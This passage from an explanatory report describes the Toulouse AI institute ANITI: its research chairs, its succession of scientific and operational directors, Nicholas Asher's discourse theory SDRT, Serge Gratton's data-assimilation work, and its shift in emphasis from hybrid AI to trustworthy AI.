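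The 19 chairs have 37 lead researchers between them. In the first period ANITI had 24 chairs, also chosen by an international jury, as its directors at the time wrote in *Bulletin No 113* (2021) of the French association for artificial intelligence (AfIA).

The number of chairs has changed since the selection. One starting chair, with 350,000 euros from ANITI, ended early in 2025 because its holder, the mathematician François Bachoc, moved to the University of Lille. Bachoc writes in *Uncertainty Quantification for Physical and Artificial Intelligence systems* that its work continues within a larger ANITI chair on trust and responsibility. Working with Inria, the national computing research institute, ANITI has also invited researchers to apply for further chairs through Choose France for Science.

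## Who has led ANITI since 2019

ANITI has two directors at a time, one for science and one for operations. Nicholas Asher, a philosopher and linguist, was the founding scientific director, and the mathematician Serge Gratton succeeded him on 1 April 2023. Romaric Redon, who came from Airbus, has taken over from Nicolas Viallet as operations director.

| Post | Holder | Dates |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific director | Nicholas Asher | April 2019 to March 2023 |
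| Scientific director | Serge Gratton | Since 1 April 2023 |
| Deputy scientific director | Mohamed Kaâniche | Until early 2022 |
| Deputy scientific director | Serge Gratton | About April 2022 to March 2023 |
| Operational director | Nicolas Viallet | In post by December 2020 and still there in September 2023 |
| Operational director | Romaric Redon | In post by November 2024 |

### How the directors divide the work

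The scientific director steers the research programme, works with the chair holders, prepares evaluation reports and organises scientific events, according to ANITI (2022). The deputy helps with all of this, looks for new partners and drafts responses to calls for projects.

The operational director's duties are less clear. Both directors help run the institute at a weekly meeting, so their duties are not strictly separate. When ANITI recruited Redon, it stressed his experience in industry and his ability to unite many people around a shared plan, which suggests the job is mainly organisation and partnerships. The general secretary, Corinne Joffre, supervises the manager of EFELIA, a teaching programme, according to ANITI's *Education board*.

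### Nicholas Asher and his theory of discourse

Asher came to AI from philosophy. He studied at Yale and Oxford, took a doctorate at Yale in 1982 and taught at the University of Texas at Austin until 2006. He became a CNRS research director at IRIT, a computer science laboratory in Toulouse. His CV, *Nicholas Asher* (ANITI, 2023), also lists service on review panels for the ANR and the European Research Council, so he knew how funders judge applications before he coordinated ANITI's in 2018. He won the CNRS silver medal in 2019, the year he became director.

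He is best known for Segmented Discourse Representation Theory (SDRT), which he set out with the linguist Alex Lascarides in *Logics of Conversation* (2003). The theory explains how the sentences of a text connect. For example, most readers of "Anna missed the meeting. Her train broke down" conclude that the breakdown happened first and caused Anna to miss the meeting, although the text mentions the breakdown second and doesn't use the word "because".

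To analyse a text with SDRT, a person or program first divides it into units of about one clause each, then links each new unit to an earlier one through a named relation. In the example, the relation is Explanation. In "Anna had a lovely evening. She ate well", it would be Elaboration, because the second sentence adds detail to the first. Several units can also combine into a larger one with its own relations.

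The result is a graph, with units as points and relations as arrows between them. SDRT defines these relations more strictly than the older Rhetorical Structure Theory and can also handle conversations among several people, according to *Japanese Discourse Structure Analysis Based on Segmented Discourse Representation Theory Using LLMs* (2026).

SDRT also needs a non-monotonic logic, in which new information can cancel an earlier conclusion. In standard logic, a valid conclusion stays valid however many premises one adds, but readers often change their minds. If the text about the train continued "But she had decided days earlier not to go", they would stop blaming the train. The graph grows and changes with each new unit, a feature that *A quantitative and typological study of Early Slavic participle clauses* (2024) uses to analyse much older texts.

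This work is clearly connected to ANITI's founding aim of combining machine learning with logical reasoning. In a hybrid system for analysing conversation, a model could learn from examples which relations are most likely, while the theory would define the possible relations and what follows from each. An engineer could then inspect the graph to see how the system had interpreted a conversation.

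But the similarity does not show that Asher's theory shaped ANITI's programme. The 24 chairs of the first period covered a much wider range of subjects, including the certification of critical systems, robot movement and air traffic. Hybrid AI was broad enough to include most of them, and it suited Toulouse's aircraft industry.

Asher still does research at ANITI as an emeritus research director. He is on the C3-PO team with Rufin VanRullen, Thomas Serre and Olivier Stasse. The team is probably the chair on "cobots" (robots that work alongside people), which Gratton and Redon describe as combining robotics, language, vision and neuroscience.

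He has also applied SDRT to large language models. With three colleagues he developed Llamipa, a language model that builds discourse graphs one unit at a time (Thompson, Chaturvedi and colleagues, *Llamipa*, 2024). Another system, described in *Nebula* (Chaturvedi, Thompson and Asher, 2024), follows building instructions in the video game Minecraft, using the structure of the conversation to help interpret them. The paper acknowledges funding from ANITI's first state grant. Both systems combine learning from data with a theory of language, although they use the theory's graphs more than its logic.

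### How Serge Gratton took over

Gratton joined the management in spring 2022, when Kaâniche left the deputy's post to direct the laboratory LAAS. A year later, ANITI (2023) announced that Gratton would replace Asher. It gave no reason, but Asher was becoming an emeritus researcher, so he had probably retired from his salaried post.

It is also unclear who chose Gratton, since ANITI's description of its governance does not mention who appoints the directors. Gratton's year as deputy suggests that the institute had prepared for the handover.

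Gratton is a professor of applied mathematics at Toulouse INP and previously worked in both private and public research. His field is numerical optimisation, the use of computers to find the values that make a quantity as small or as large as possible. He sits on the editorial boards of two journals on the subject and had supervised about 20 doctoral students by 2022.

During ANITI's first period he held a chair in "data assimilation and machine learning with physical constraints". Data assimilation combines a model's forecast with new measurements. Suppose a weather model predicts 20°C and a thermometer shows 22°C. The best estimate, x, is the value that minimises

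(x − 20)²/a + (x − 22)²/b

where a and b are the typical squared errors of the model and the thermometer. If the two are equally reliable, the answer is 21°C. If a is 4 and b is 1, the thermometer counts for more and the answer is 21.6°C. Forecasters solve the same kind of problem for millions of quantities at once, which is why they need efficient optimisation methods.

The other half of the chair's title refers to making a machine-learning system consistent with the laws of physics. This is also hybrid AI, but the "model" is a set of physical equations, while Asher's is a logic of language.

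Gratton was also the scientific lead of ANITI's certifiable AI programme. His operational counterpart was Grégory Flandin, who directed the industrial programme DEEL. In December 2020, ANITI and IRT Saint Exupéry signed an agreement to move DEEL into the certifiable AI programme, according to IRT Saint Exupéry (2020). Gratton therefore had experience of ANITI's largest collaboration with industry before he became director.

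Gratton led the application for the AI Cluster grant, building on existing plans for ANITI's next phase, "ANITI.2". The institute had opened the competition for new chairs in February 2023, while Asher was still director. The state published its call for applications ten weeks after Gratton took over.

### From hybrid AI to trustworthy AI

ANITI's public description of its aims changed between the two grants.

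| | 2019–2020 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Main theme | Hybrid AI | Efficient and trustworthy AI |
| Qualities sought | Explainability, reliability, fairness, social acceptability | Explainability, reliability, fairness, robustness |
| Main applications | Transport and industry | Transport, industry and the environment |
| Research programmes | Acceptable, certifiable and collaborative AI | Eight planned, including certifiable AI, critical processes and simulation |
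| Generative AI | Not mentioned | A central reason for concern about trust |

The qualities that ANITI wants from AI have hardly changed. In its early slides, ANITI presented hybrid AI as the method and reliable, explainable systems as the goal. By 2024 it was putting the goal first, but it has kept the method. In November 2026 its home page, *Pôle majeur de l'intelligence artificielle*, still had the headline "Hybrid AI".

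The first jury had already recommended the environment as a theme for Toulouse. In 2024 Université de Toulouse announced plans to use trustworthy AI to predict the climate and manage extreme events. Some of the new chairs cover meteorology, remote sensing, and inland and coastal waters, and by November 2026 ANITI also had a programme called AI4ENV.

It is hard to tell what caused these changes, because three possible causes came within seven months of each other. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Gratton became director in April 2023 and the ANR published its call in June.

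Gratton's influence on ANITI is most plausible in its work on the environment. In April 2022, before the other two events, he wanted ANITI to expand into new fields of application, and data assimilation is a standard tool of weather forecasting. But he did not need to impose the subject, because Toulouse has many researchers in the field, and both Météo-France and the research centre CERFACS now have seats on the steering committee.

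There is less reason to credit him with the emphasis on trust. ANITI had a certifiable AI programme from the beginning, and Asher's recent papers dealt with related problems, including a 2022 paper on fair and adequate explanations and a 2023 paper on whether language models' answers stay faithful to the text they are given.

The state's call probably had an indirect effect. The criteria in the ANR's report on the competition reward research in the priority sectors of the national AI strategy and research that meets employers' needs. They do not mention trustworthy AI, and they mention the environment only in relation to each project's own impact. ANITI's wording also seems to have changed while it prepared its application. In March 2023 Gratton spoke of "human-centered AI", but by 12 September, about two weeks before the deadline, ANITI was promising "high-performance, trusted AI".

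ANITI itself emphasises generative AI as the reason. In their 2024 slides, Gratton and Redon describe 2023 as the year of generative AI, put factual errors at 20% even for the best systems, and ask what this would mean for systems on which people's safety depends. The research changed too. One of the first chairs studied argumentation in data-driven AI, and the 2024 list has a chair on argumentation in large language models. A new programme on critical processes covers hallucinations, false statements that a model presents as fact.

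These explanations come from material promoting the institute, so they may overstate how much generative AI influenced the decision. Generative AI does not explain the move into environmental research, and much of the work on trust predates it. The European Union's AI Act may also have played a part, since the university federation expected companies in many sectors to need ANITI's methods to comply with it. Generative AI and the new law probably gave ANITI a stronger public argument for work it was already doing.

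### From Nicolas Viallet to Romaric Redon

Viallet was in charge of operations by December 2020, but the date of his appointment is uncertain. IRT Saint Exupéry's press kit lists him as "directeur général", which could imply he ranked above Asher. ANITI later called him operational director and presented him and Gratton side by side, so the earlier title probably did not mean he outranked the scientific director.

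Redon joined in early September 2023 to help prepare the AI Cluster application. According to ANITI (2023), he was to replace Viallet in January 2024 if the application succeeded. But the state did not announce the winners until May 2024, so the handover may have happened later than planned. He was in post by November 2024, when he and Gratton presented the new programme.

Redon had worked in AI for 24 years, first at a start-up and then at Airbus. There he led an AI research team, ran the data laboratory of the defence and space division and took charge of the group's AI technology roadmap. His appointment gives ANITI an operational director who knows what a large manufacturer needs from research, and it strengthens the institute's existing links with Airbus. It is unclear from the announcement whether Redon left Airbus or came on secondment.

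Gratton and Redon probably still hold their posts in late 2026. The latest confirmation is from July, when ANITI listed both on its steering committee page. Parts of that page were out of date, but ANITI had changed the name of Airbus's representative there earlier in the year, so it would probably have updated the directors' names too if either had left by then.
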